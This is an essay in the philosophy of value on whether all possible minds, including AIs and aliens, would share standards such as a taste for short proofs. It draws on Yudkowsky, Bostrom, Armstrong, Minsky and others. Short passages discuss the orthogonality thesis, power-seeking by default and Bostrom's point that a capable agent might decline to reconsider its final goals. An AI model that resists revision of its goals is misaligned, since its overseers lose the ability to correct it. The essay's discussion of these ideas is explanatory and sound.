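# Whether All Possible Minds Would Share a Standard of Beauty or Value, and Whether a Mathematical Universe Would Make It Likely

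## What it would mean for all possible minds to share a standard

Whether all possible minds would share a standard of beauty or value is a question in the philosophy of value that extends an old dispute about taste to minds nobody has met. A standard here is a rule by which a mind ranks things as better or worse, or as more or less beautiful. People have bodies, ancestors and a planet in common, so even if they all agreed about what is beautiful, a mind with an entirely different origin might not. Abstract standards, such as a preference for simplicity, symmetry or short descriptions, seem most likely to be shared by such different minds.

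The physicist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis (MUH) claims that external physical reality is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract elements with relations between them and no further properties. If Tegmark is right, every mind is part of such a structure, and a taste for mathematical qualities might seem more like a response to what the world is than a human quirk. That conclusion might not follow from the hypothesis, so the two need separate arguments.

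### A short proof and a long one

Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs, one of ten lines and one of four thousand. Would a mind with no ancestor, body or culture in common with ours prefer the short one?

Mathematicians have often written as though any competent mind would share their standards. David Hilbert meant to include a 24th problem in the list he presented in Paris in 1900, asking for "criteria of simplicity" in proofs. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later, and *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) reproduces the wording. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Paul Erdős liked to speak of an imaginary Book that contains the best proofs, and that G. H. Hardy listed economy among six marks of a beautiful proof.

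The evidence that people have this preference is more mixed than such remarks suggest. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how accurately each of eighty adjectives described it. The ratings for "beautiful" and "simple" were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). Sa and colleagues showed mathematicians pairs of equations and asked which was more beautiful, and the mathematicians tended to choose the shorter one. Among the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by nearly a quarter of the gap between the best and the worst. The Chinese mathematicians leaned the same way, but the effect was not statistically significant. Part of the conflict is probably verbal, since "simple" can mean easy or shallow as well as short, while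 a character count measures only length. The results may also differ because an equation is much smaller than a proof.

Programs that prove theorems hint at how a prover without the preference behaves. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) examines proofs from language models trained with a reward for each correct proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The reward does not depend on the proof's length. One such model, Seed-Prover, wrote a 4,357-line proof for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with about sixteen times as many characters as the informal proof. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes the same tendency toward long proofs in a series of provers that learned only from success and failure.

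Raw line counts overstate the contrast between machine and human proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Proofs can be shortened by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. The machine proofs had achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, and mathlib had achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the gap was smaller, at 55% and 86%. Most of the extra length in the OpenAI proofs came from heavier use of automation.

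These models learned from text that people wrote, so they are poor stand-ins for an alien. But they make it hard to believe that skill at proving automatically brings a preference for short proofs. A training signal that ignores proof length seems to leave it largely unconstrained.

### What counts as a possible mind

A possible mind is any system that could exist and that represents its surroundings and selects actions or judgements, whatever its origin. Mind-space is the set of all possible minds. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the "space of possible minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every artificial intelligence that anyone might build.

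There is no generally accepted definition of "mind". The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) acknowledges this in *The Universe of Minds*, then defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment" and treats minds as computer programs. Sloman, quoted by Ball (2022) in *The Book of Minds*, doubted that there was "one major boundary between things with and without minds". Ball reports that Sloman's range of systems extended down to thermostats.

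A thermostat registers a temperature and switches a heater on or off, so on a generous reading it represents its surroundings and selects an action. If it counts as a mind, the claim that every mind prefers short proofs is false, because a thermostat doesn't prefer any proof to another. To avoid such trivial refutations, the claim should be limited to minds that can represent the things a standard ranks, since only those minds can accept or reject the standard.

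Defining "mind" too narrowly causes the opposite problem. Suppose someone claims that all minds prefer short proofs, encounters a prover that doesn't, and replies that anything so obtuse is not a mind. No discovery could then count against the claim, because it would only describe how that person uses the word "mind". Yudkowsky (2008) mentions in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that he has seen people try to argue this way.

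A definition of "mind" can also build in agreement in ways that are easy to miss. Yampolskiy proposes that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs. If an observer counted as minds only the things she understood in that sense, she would find that all minds agreed with her because her definition excluded any that didn't. Similarly, if someone requires a mind to be intelligent and measures intelligence by success at finding short descriptions, the definition already contains much of the conclusion. A reasonable check is whether one could recognise something as a mind before learning what it likes.

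### How many minds would have to agree

The claim "all minds share this standard" can be much stronger or weaker depending on how it is read. Taken literally, it covers every possible mind, or at least every one that can represent the objects in question. A single counterexample would refute it, even a mind that could exist but doesn't. There are so many possible minds that it is easy to expect a counterexample.

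A more cautious claim is that almost all minds share the standard. But "almost all" of an infinite collection has no fixed meaning without a measure, a rule that gives weights to the members of the collection to determine which are typical. For example, the proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are listed. In the usual order, every second number is even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only every third number is even, although both lists contain the same numbers.

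The same problem arises for minds if Yampolskiy is right that they form an infinite list of programs. *Artificial Fun* (2016) argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, because minds are algorithms and human minds can run only a limited number of them. The conclusion doesn't follow. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by copying one mind repeatedly, giving each copy a new favourite number or a longer pause between its steps. None of these copies is more intelligent than the original, so the existence of infinitely many non-human minds doesn't show what a typical one is like.

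One can also give up counting minds and claim only that all minds that evolved, or all minds that can solve hard problems, share the standard. Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, recommends studying minds by their niches, the sets of requirements that different sorts of minds meet. The conditional claim assumes that some requirements are strict enough to force similar solutions on any mind that meets them. This restriction differs from refusing to call dissenters minds, as long as one can check whether a mind meets the condition without first checking whether it shares the standard. Evolution qualifies because whether a creature evolved is a fact about its history. But if "hard problem" turned out to mean "the problem of finding the shortest proof", the claim would be empty again, because the condition would already include the standard.

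The weakest version worth arguing over is that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds share the standard. Claiming only that some minds share it would be too weak, because we already know that at least a few human mathematicians love short proofs. It would be surprising if even one mind in ten shared the standard. This version also needs a measure over possible minds to define the fraction.

If every possible mind shares a standard, then every evolved mind does. But agreement among all evolved minds wouldn't imply agreement among almost all possible minds, or the reverse, because evolved minds might be a vanishingly small share of the total. Evidence from animals and people, however good, therefore bears first on the claim about evolved minds. Extending it to almost all possible minds takes a further argument about how to weight different kinds of minds.

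### Using a standard, caring about it, and its being correct

Something has instrumental value for a mind if the mind seeks it as a means to something else. Short proofs can have this kind of value. Gu and colleagues built a program that shortened machine-made proofs by an average of 87% on one set of problems and 57% on another. In preliminary tests, 28% of proofs ran at least one and a half times as fast in Lean after shortening, and a model trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better on a benchmark than one trained on the originals. Any mind with limited time or memory could have similar reasons to seek short proofs.

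Something has final value for a mind if the mind cares about it for its own sake. A mathematician who spends a month looking for a ten-line proof of a theorem that nobody doubts, with no use for it in mind, seems to value brevity for its own sake. To test whether a mind values brevity this way or only for its benefits, one could make a short proof and a long one equally easy to check, store and teach, and see whether the mind still cares which it gets. Actual minds are harder to classify, since a habit that began because it was useful can persist after it stops being useful. But the difference is still large. Two species might both insist on short proofs, one to cure a disease and the other to win a war, and have no final value in common.

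Neither sort of sharing settles whether the standard is correct, for example whether short proofs really are better regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* describes how Immanuel Kant distinguished judgements of beauty from personal likings. On his view, someone who enjoys Canary wine reports a personal liking, while someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree, without necessarily predicting that they will, and the majority can be wrong. Whether judgements of beauty or value can meet that demand is part of the dispute.

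Agreement can't prove correctness, because a common cause can produce agreement whether or not the judgments are correct. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch will show the same wrong temperature. Sa and colleagues had 24 British and 24 Chinese mathematicians judge the beauty of the same twenty equations. The two groups' scores matched closely (a correlation of 0.85), and both groups rated Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, highest. Sa and colleagues point out that this doesn't imply that mathematical beauty is objective. They also doubt that the two groups simply share one mathematical culture, though they grant that Western and Chinese mathematics have had extensive contact. Another common cause could be the human brain, which all 48 judges shared.

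Agreement among minds of separate origin would be better evidence that a standard is correct, because fewer common causes could explain it. One possible common cause would remain, since the standard might work equally well for all of them. If every old civilisation in the galaxy liked short proofs because they save effort, that would fully explain the agreement, which would then be little evidence of correctness. Agreement supports correctness to the extent that usefulness and shared history do not explain it.

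Disagreement between minds does not prove that they share no standard. A species that kept making mistakes in addition would cast no doubt on arithmetic. Some apparent disagreements are only differences in what minds enjoy. A mind that delights in short proofs and a mind that delights in magnetic fields contradict each other only if one affirms a ranking that the other denies. Disagreement is still some evidence against a shared standard. If two well-informed minds keep ranking the same two proofs in opposite orders, and nobody can find an error on either side, anyone who believes there is a correct ranking needs to explain what one of them has missed.

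### Short descriptions and symmetries

"Simplicity" runs together at least two properties that have exact definitions. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a given reference machine, which is the universal computer, or coding scheme, relative to which one measures. Another name for it is Kolmogorov complexity. For an object $x$ and a machine $M$,

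$$K_M(x) = \min\{\,|p| : M(p) = x\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits.

A program can produce a row of a thousand zeros with the instruction "print 0 a thousand times". The number 1,000 takes ten binary digits to write, and the rest of the instruction adds a modest fixed length. If we instead toss a coin a thousand times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the row will produce it. There are $2^{1000}$ possible rows and fewer than $2^{990}$ programs of under 990 bits, and each program produces at most one row. So fewer than one row in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

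Description length varies with the reference machine, and no general procedure can compute it, as Yampolskiy notes. The length of a proof also depends on the formal system. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) cites Gödel's speed-up theorem, by which the shortest proofs of one statement in two systems can differ by any computable function, so a proof that fills a page in one system may fill a library in another. An alien with an unfamiliar logic could thus love brevity as much as Hilbert did and still choose a different proof. Simplicity in proofs can also be measured by things other than length. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) treats the number of inference steps as the usual measure and suggests others, including how tangled the paths from the axioms are.

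A symmetry, or automorphism, is a rearrangement of an object's parts that leaves all relations between them unchanged. Suppose the corners of a square are numbered 1 to 4 in order round the edge, and the relation is "joined by a side". The square has four rotations (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections (two across lines through opposite corners, two across lines through the midpoints of opposite sides). All eight carry neighbouring corners to neighbouring corners. The other 16 of the 24 possible rearrangements each send at least one side to a diagonal. For instance, swapping only corners 1 and 2 sends the side between 2 and 3 to the diagonal between 1 and 3.

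An object can have a short description and no symmetry, apart from the trivial one of leaving everything in place. For example, a tiny program can list the numbers from 1 to 1,000, but any rearrangement that moves even one of them disturbs their order by size. An object can also be symmetric and still need a fairly long description. Suppose a row consists of a thousand coin tosses followed by the same tosses backwards, and the only relation between places is being next to each other. The row has mirror symmetry, which roughly halves its description because the second half can be worked out from the first, but the shortest description still takes about a thousand bits. A mind that prized symmetry above all would choose the mirrored tosses over the ordered numbers, while a mind that prized short descriptions would choose the numbers. An argument that all minds must love one of these properties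 would therefore need further work to show that they must love the other.

The table sets out the claims, using short proofs as the example. Each claim in the first four rows has two versions, one about use and one about final value. Correctness is a separate question because it doesn't depend on how many minds agree.

| Claim | What it means for short proofs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
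| Every possible mind shares the standard | Any mind that can represent proofs prefers the short one | One possible mind that doesn't |
| Almost all minds share it | The exceptions have negligible weight under a stated measure | A better-supported measure that gives the exceptions real weight |
| All minds that evolved, or that can solve hard problems, share it | Evolution, or the demands of hard problems, always leads to the preference | One evolved or capable mind without the preference |
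| A non-tiny fraction of minds share it | Minds with the preference have more than negligible weight under a stated measure | A better-supported measure that gives them almost none |
| Minds use the standard because it works | They choose short proofs to save time, memory or effort | Minds that gain nothing from brevity |
| Minds value it finally | They still choose the short proof when nothing else hangs on the choice | A preference that disappears along with the benefit |
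| The standard is correct | Short proofs are better, whoever thinks so | An argument that nothing could make one ranking right; a headcount isn't enough |

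## The case that no standard is shared by every possible mind

In his June 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued that however convincing the case for a standard may seem to us, some possible mind would reject it. He explained how one could build such a mind, and repeated an argument from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that relies on the sheer number of possible minds.

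### Building a dissenter, and counting them

Yudkowsky's premise is that a mind is a physical system, so every step of its thinking must happen in some physical part of it. Suppose a machine hears an argument for preferring short proofs, and a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts it. No law of physics forbids a second machine that is identical except that, at the right moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under that transistor and sets the output to −3 volts, so the machine rejects the argument.

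Yudkowsky argues that for any mind that accepts an argument, one could build a nearly identical mind containing a little grey man who switches its output to rejection. An argument that convinced every mind would somehow have to stop the grey man, and Yudkowsky pictures this as a little blue woman who climbs out of nowhere and strangles him. One could build a machine that contains a blue woman too, but a universal argument would need her in every machine, including those built without her. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

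One reader objected that the machine with the grey man isn't really a dissenting mind. He imagined a digital copy of himself wired to a device that resets the copy whenever it hears a certain question, and said he would call the copy a mind but consider the device separate from it. The objection is fair, because when a foreign part overrides one of a mind's verdicts, the mind seems more faulty than dissenting. A better example would be a mind whose disagreement fits the rest of its thinking, and such a mind is easy to describe when the disagreement is about tastes in patterns.

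The counting argument relies on the number of possible minds, without constructing any. A trillion bits can take $2^{10^{12}}$ different values, a number with about 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky says that a claim about all minds specifiable in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the trillionth chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

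Another reader applied the same reasoning to the whole numbers from one to a trillion. The claim that all of them are positive has a trillion chances to be false, yet it is true. A large collection guarantees an exception only if its members vary in the relevant way. The endless copies of one mind that Yampolskiy describes, for instance, would all love short proofs if the original did. We also can't simply search all possible programs for a mind that doesn't share the standard because, as Yampolskiy points out, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a non-trivial property such as being a mind.

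The count is therefore a reason to be suspicious of universal claims, but refuting any particular one requires the construction.

### Why removing every assumption leaves a rock

Yudkowsky says that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock. This is a reply to the objection that the dissenter is merely biased, and that the real test is what a mind would conclude if it started with no assumptions. He thinks many philosophers have hoped for such a judge, an ideal student "of perfect emptiness" whom a sound argument would persuade.

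His example concerns a barrel of coloured balls. You draw four red balls and one white one. How likely is the next to be red? Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws:

$$\frac{4+1}{5+2} = \frac{5}{7}$$

Yudkowsky says another mind could follow Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, and arrive at 2/7 because it started with different beliefs about the barrel. A mind can even start with beliefs that prevent it from learning. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 LessWrong post, quotes his example of a mind that is sure a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, choosing each one separately with a one in four chance of red. After seeing three reds in a row, this mind still gives the fourth ball a one in four chance of red, because it believes that the color of one ball gives no information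 about the others.

All these minds apply Bayes's rule correctly. The rule revises existing beliefs, so taking away their starting beliefs would leave them with no estimate, rather than a fairer one.

The same goes for beauty. Setting aside upbringing, culture and the human brain to find the true standard could remove real distortions, such as a fondness for familiar notation. But someone who set aside every rule by which they rank proofs would no longer have a ranking. It doesn't follow that all starting points are equally good, since the mind that believes in the monkey will predict badly if somebody filled the urn in another way. But a defender of a shared standard has to explain why minds would share a starting point, or why one is better than another, without appealing to a mind that has no starting point.

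### Reversing a taste for short descriptions

Take a mind that finds patterns beautiful to the extent that they have short descriptions. Since description length is uncomputable, suppose it uses a compression program instead, and let $C(x)$ be the length of the compressed version of pattern $x$. The mind gives each pattern the score

$$B(x) = -C(x)$$

and the higher the score, the more beautiful it finds the pattern. Now build a twin that is identical except for the sign:

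$$B'(x) = +C(x)$$

Suppose the original mind and its twin each see two rows of a thousand binary digits, one all zeros and the other produced by coin tosses. The original admires the zeros, which compress to almost nothing, and finds the coin tosses ugly. The twin prefers the coin tosses. It understands patterns just as well as the original does, since it has to find the short description of the zeros before it can dislike them for having one.

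The twin is a better dissenter than the machine with the grey man, because no foreign part interferes with the twin's judgement and its taste is consistent across all patterns. One could also recognise the twin as a mind before learning what it likes.

The twin still has instrumental reasons to use short descriptions. If its memory is limited, it will compress its records, and if it wants to predict the weather, it will look for regularities. It may find this work distasteful, as a person may dislike a medicine they need. So two minds can rely equally on short descriptions and still disagree about whether they are beautiful.

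Hardly any rows compress much, so the twin finds nearly all rows about equally beautiful, while the original finds nearly all of them about equally dull. The twin's standard may be too easy to satisfy to count as a standard of beauty, but other minds could disagree with the original and be more selective. A mind could like rows best when they compress to exactly half their length, which very few do, and dislike both the zeros and the coin tosses. Multiplying the score by zero gives a mind that understands length but doesn't care about it. Symmetry isn't a universal standard either, because a mind that can count a pattern's symmetries can prefer patterns with fewer of them.

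### Whether more intelligence would change the taste

The twin might not come to love brevity, however intelligent it became. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent mind could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi for ever.

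The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. He thinks the thesis would hold even if beliefs alone could motivate an agent, as long as the agent could have standing desires strong enough to override that motivation.

Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, since a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side and says only that the man could still be highly intelligent. So the thesis allows for a brilliant twin without settling whether the twin is missing something.

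In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. A mind whose main goal is to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any mind that had it. He defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The twin's taste meets both conditions, because it is no more complex than the original's and concerns only patterns.

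Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines giving an agent of that kind some goal and asking it to design a realistic agent with the same goal. If the design succeeds, an intelligent agent with that goal can exist. Someone who denies that such an agent can exist must say that even a designer with unlimited resources would fail, and that a wealthy human society could not achieve the goal however much it wanted to. The second claim is plainly false for the twin's goal, because people who badly wanted patternless rows could toss coins.

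He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A mind of ordinary intelligence, with any goal at all, could ask the oracle which action would serve that goal best. Together, they would form a superintelligent agent with the ordinary mind's goal. Anyone who thinks great intelligence always brings a love of brevity has to explain why the oracle would be impossible, or why its answers would be no use to the ordinary mind.

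Armstrong says that, for agents people could build, his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. But the claim about every possible mind only requires that the twin be possible, not that people could build it.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues against separating goals from intelligence. He calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ forms, too many for any physical system to score against a single goal. Working minds can choose because they have many preferences, evolved or learned, that direct them to what is relevant and keep them from considering nearly everything else. A mind with one goal and no such preferences would face what researchers call the frame problem, and could never finish deciding what to do.

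This is a good argument against a mind that only prefers long descriptions. But the twin has all of the original's useful preferences, including any habit of trying simple hypotheses first, and differs only in which patterns it finds beautiful. Heylighen himself describes evolved minds as holding many values that often conflict, and such a mind could easily hold an unusual one.

### The same argument in mathematics and science

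If one dissenting mind were enough to show that a standard is arbitrary, logic would be arbitrary too. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the Tortoise imagines someone who accepts an argument's premises but refuses its conclusion. Achilles adds another premise to force the conclusion, but such a person can accept that premise and still refuse the conclusion, and the same is true of every further premise.

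Other possible minds expect a thing to happen less the more often it has happened before. They would cite a method's past failures as a reason to keep using it. Still others might believe that the Earth is young, whatever evidence they saw. Few people would conclude from this that the Earth has no particular age. By the same reasoning, a mind that nobody can talk out of loving long descriptions doesn't show that there is no fact about what is beautiful. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's conclusion that objectivity, wherever it comes from, can't come from an argument that persuades every physically possible mind.

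Yet the twin differs from the minds that get logic or science wrong. A reader of the 2013 post distinguished an argument that would persuade anything at all, even a rock, from one that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. He thought physics had arguments of the second kind, but that no argument would bring a sane mind devoted to making paperclips to value beauty or justice. Another reader worried that "sane" might just mean "persuaded by what persuades us", which would make the claim circular. To avoid this, a third suggested calling a mind sane if it tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence.

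By that test, the mind that expects the past not to repeat itself is not sane, since it is surprised every morning when the sun rises. The twin, however, predicts sunrises and everything else as well as the original does. The comparison with mathematics and science therefore shows that disagreement alone doesn't make a standard arbitrary, but it doesn't give us a way to show that the twin is mistaken. Someone who believes that short descriptions really are more beautiful can say that the twin's ranking is wrong, even though no prediction will ever reveal the error. This position is consistent, but it needs a separate argument that there is something for the twin to be wrong about.

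### Minds that have to function

Several readers in 2008 protested that nobody had claimed agreement among all minds, however irrational. They thought the serious claim was about rational minds, or minds that can cope with the real world. A comment on the 2013 post gives the example of a mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a drink will kill it, and concludes that it should take the drink. Such a mind would soon die. The commenter argued that if we consider only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, some arguments are universally compelling, at least in mathematics.

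One of the readers in 2008 went further and suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds might vary less than human minds do if they have to look after themselves, compete for resources and live among others. Similarly, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, expected agreement because all minds face limits of time, space and materials.

Requiring a mind to function rules out many strange reasoners, but not all. A mind might reject modus ponens only on subjects where knowing the truth would harm it, and do well as a result. Whether a mind functions also depends on its environment. A mind that expected patterns to break would do well in a world where they usually did.

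More importantly, the requirement mainly concerns how a mind reasons, and the twin reasons well. Under the test proposed in the comment about the poisoned drink, a mind functions if it gets what it desires more often than it would without the desire. The twin passes easily because it wants rows of coin tosses, and coins are easy to get.

If the twin had evolved, though, its taste might have made it less likely to survive. Heylighen describes an animal that spits out a bitter berry without knowing anything about poison. Its dislike of the taste stands in for the death that would otherwise have removed it from the population. In this way, natural selection can produce creatures that like or dislike something for its own sake, even though it was originally only useful or harmful. If finding short descriptions helps creatures survive, those that enjoy finding them may do better than those that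 are disgusted by finding them.

This is a reason to expect few twins among evolved minds, though it isn't clear how strong a reason. Evolution might produce minds that enjoy searching for regularities but don't care for the short description at the end. And a breeder who fed only the creatures that preferred patternless rows could presumably evolve some twins, so even a claim about every mind that could evolve looks too strong.

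Some philosophers expect minds to reach agreement through moral reflection rather than through survival. If they are right, the twin's taste might change as it reflects. But Bostrom notes that an agent usually has a reason to keep its current final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A capable twin might therefore decline to reconsider its taste.

### Counting without weights

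Gyges (2026), in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects to counting arguments about possible minds, mainly the one predicting that advanced AI will almost certainly be hostile to people. The objection also applies to the argument that hardly any minds could share a love of short descriptions because it is only one taste among countless others. That conclusion is stronger than the one Yudkowsky drew from the counting argument in the 2008 essays.

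Gyges compares the reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. The creationist notes that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, and concludes that evolution could never have found one. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking them at random. The proteins that detect red and green light, for example, are about 96% alike, so it is fairly easy to get from one to the other. Likewise, how likely a mind with a particular taste is to arise depends on the process that produces minds, not on how many possible minds have that taste.

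Even if the question covers all possible minds, whether or not they will ever arise, one has to decide how to count them, and nothing in the argument justifies giving every description equal weight. The trillion-bit limit also depends on the reference machine, which Yudkowsky's essays don't specify. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), uses the fact that a program written for one universal computer will run on another if you put a fixed translating program in front of it. The translator adds to the length, so a mind that fits into a trillion bits on one machine may exceed the limit on another, and the share of minds under the limit that love brevity may also change.

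Other weightings favour minds with short programs, but they don't obviously help the lover of brevity, since the twin's program differs from the original's by little more than a minus sign. If the reversal adds three bits and each extra bit halves a mind's weight, the twin still has an eighth of the original's weight.

None of this weakens the claim that at least one possible mind doesn't share the standard, because that claim doesn't depend on how possible minds are weighted. Gyges accepts that a large space can show that something is possible in principle. A later version of the counting argument, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, describes a billion yes-or-no choices in the design of a mind. It grants that most minds might still share some property, and claims only that one could perhaps find a special case that lacks it.

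Claims about "most" goals also require a way to weight the possible goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses one such claim, that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power.

### Which claims the case defeats

Not every possible mind shares a standard of brevity or symmetry, because a mind could lack either one and still be a mind. The same is true of any other standard that a mind can do without. The only things that all possible minds must share are those that the definition of "mind" already includes, such as representing one's surroundings, so finding that they share them would not be a discovery.

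The twin can solve any problem the original can, so it is also a counterexample to the more modest claim that every mind capable of solving hard problems values short descriptions for their own sake. It may still be true that every such mind with limited time and memory uses short descriptions, since the twin does too.

No one can say whether almost all minds, or even more than a tiny fraction of them, share a taste for brevity without first justifying a way of weighting minds. Minds that evolve naturally might still come to share it, because describing a twin doesn't show that natural selection would ever produce one. Short descriptions might also really be more beautiful even though the twin disagrees, but anyone who thinks so must explain what the twin has got wrong.

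## The case from shared problems: Minsky on why aliens would think like us

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) made the strongest early case that separately evolved minds would resemble each other. He thought we could converse with aliens, if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. He also called his arguments "very weak" and said that, for brevity, he would pretend things were clearer than they are.

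### Limited space, time and materials

Minsky calls his first argument "economics". Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so a mind's power depends on how well it manages them. To do that, it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. The concept of an object lets it keep track of what fills space, and the concept of a goal lets it decide how to use its time, including how long to think. Minsky expects these concepts to evolve everywhere because they are easy to evolve and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives.

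Minsky argues that a mind needs the concept of an object to learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has $2^{50}$ subsets, about a quadrillion, and any of them might be the one that matters. A mind that compared whole scenes would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from what it had seen. If it groups features into objects, it can recognise the same predator in a new place. Symbols for causes then help it work out which of its actions will change what it sees.

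Aliens might instead perceive each scene as a whole, but Minsky argues that this has disadvantages its admirers overlook. He compares it to storing memories as holograms, which makes it easy to check whether one picture contains another, but hard to check whether a picture contains two parts related in a certain way. A mind that divides a problem into parts can also use all its machinery on each part in turn.

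Minsky even expects alien languages to have something like nouns for objects, verbs for changes, and clauses inside other clauses. In a later discussion of the essay published by Diaphanes, one speaker accepts the nouns and verbs but doubts most of the rest, noting that some human languages mostly don't mark number.

Minsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems quickly, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. His claim isn't circular, because we could tell that aliens had built a spaceship without knowing whether they thought in terms of objects. The weak point is his premise that there are no easy alternatives, which he supports mainly by saying he can't think of any. For example, he expects aliens to solve problems by replacing each difficulty with smaller ones, as in a theory Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s, but he admits he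 can't prove that they must.

### The experiment with small machines

In his second argument, the sparseness principle, Minsky claims that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two tend to be identical. If so, even minds with very different origins should keep finding exactly the same ideas when they search among simple processes.

Minsky's evidence is an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

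Minsky and Bobrow listed the possible sets of rules, starting with the smallest, and examined what each machine did. A machine with two states and two symbols needs an instruction for each of the four combinations of state and symbol. There are eight possible instructions (two symbols to write × two directions × two next states), so there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ machines.

The first few thousand machines showed only a few kinds of behaviour. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. Minsky reports that all the remaining machines, the only ones that did anything interesting, repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. A very simple machine can do this by moving right past every 1 and writing a 1 on every blank before moving right again. Once it reaches the end of a row of 1s, it lengthens the row by one at each step.

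Minsky called these counting machines A-machines. He supposed that machines that count in a similar but not identical way, which he called B-machines, would appear much later in the list because even the simplest would be far more complicated. A growing mind would therefore come across many A-machines before its first B-machine.

### An arithmetic without the number 4

Lengthening a row of 1s is only part of arithmetic. To show that arithmetic as a whole is just as isolated, Minsky asks readers to build a number system that skips 4.

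The numbers are now 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on. To add 2 and 2, start at 2 and take two steps along the list, to 3 and then to 5. So 2 + 2 = 5, and 5 is even. Adding 3 and 3 gives 7, so 7 is even too. The number 5 is four steps from zero, so adding 5 to itself means taking four steps on from 5, to 9. The number 5 is no longer prime, since it is 2 × 2, but 6 now is.

Everything works, because each number from 5 upwards has taken over the role of the one before it. Let $f(n)$ be the new name of the old number $n$, so that $f(n) = n$ up to 3 and $f(n) = n + 1$ from 4 onwards. Then addition in the new system, written $\oplus$, obeys

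$$f(a) \oplus f(b) = f(a + b)$$

and multiplication follows the same pattern. The new system is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. If we refuse to rename anything and keep the old sum 2 + 3 = 5 alongside the new 2 + 2 = 5, then subtracting 2 from both gives 3 = 2, and the numbers start to collapse into one another.

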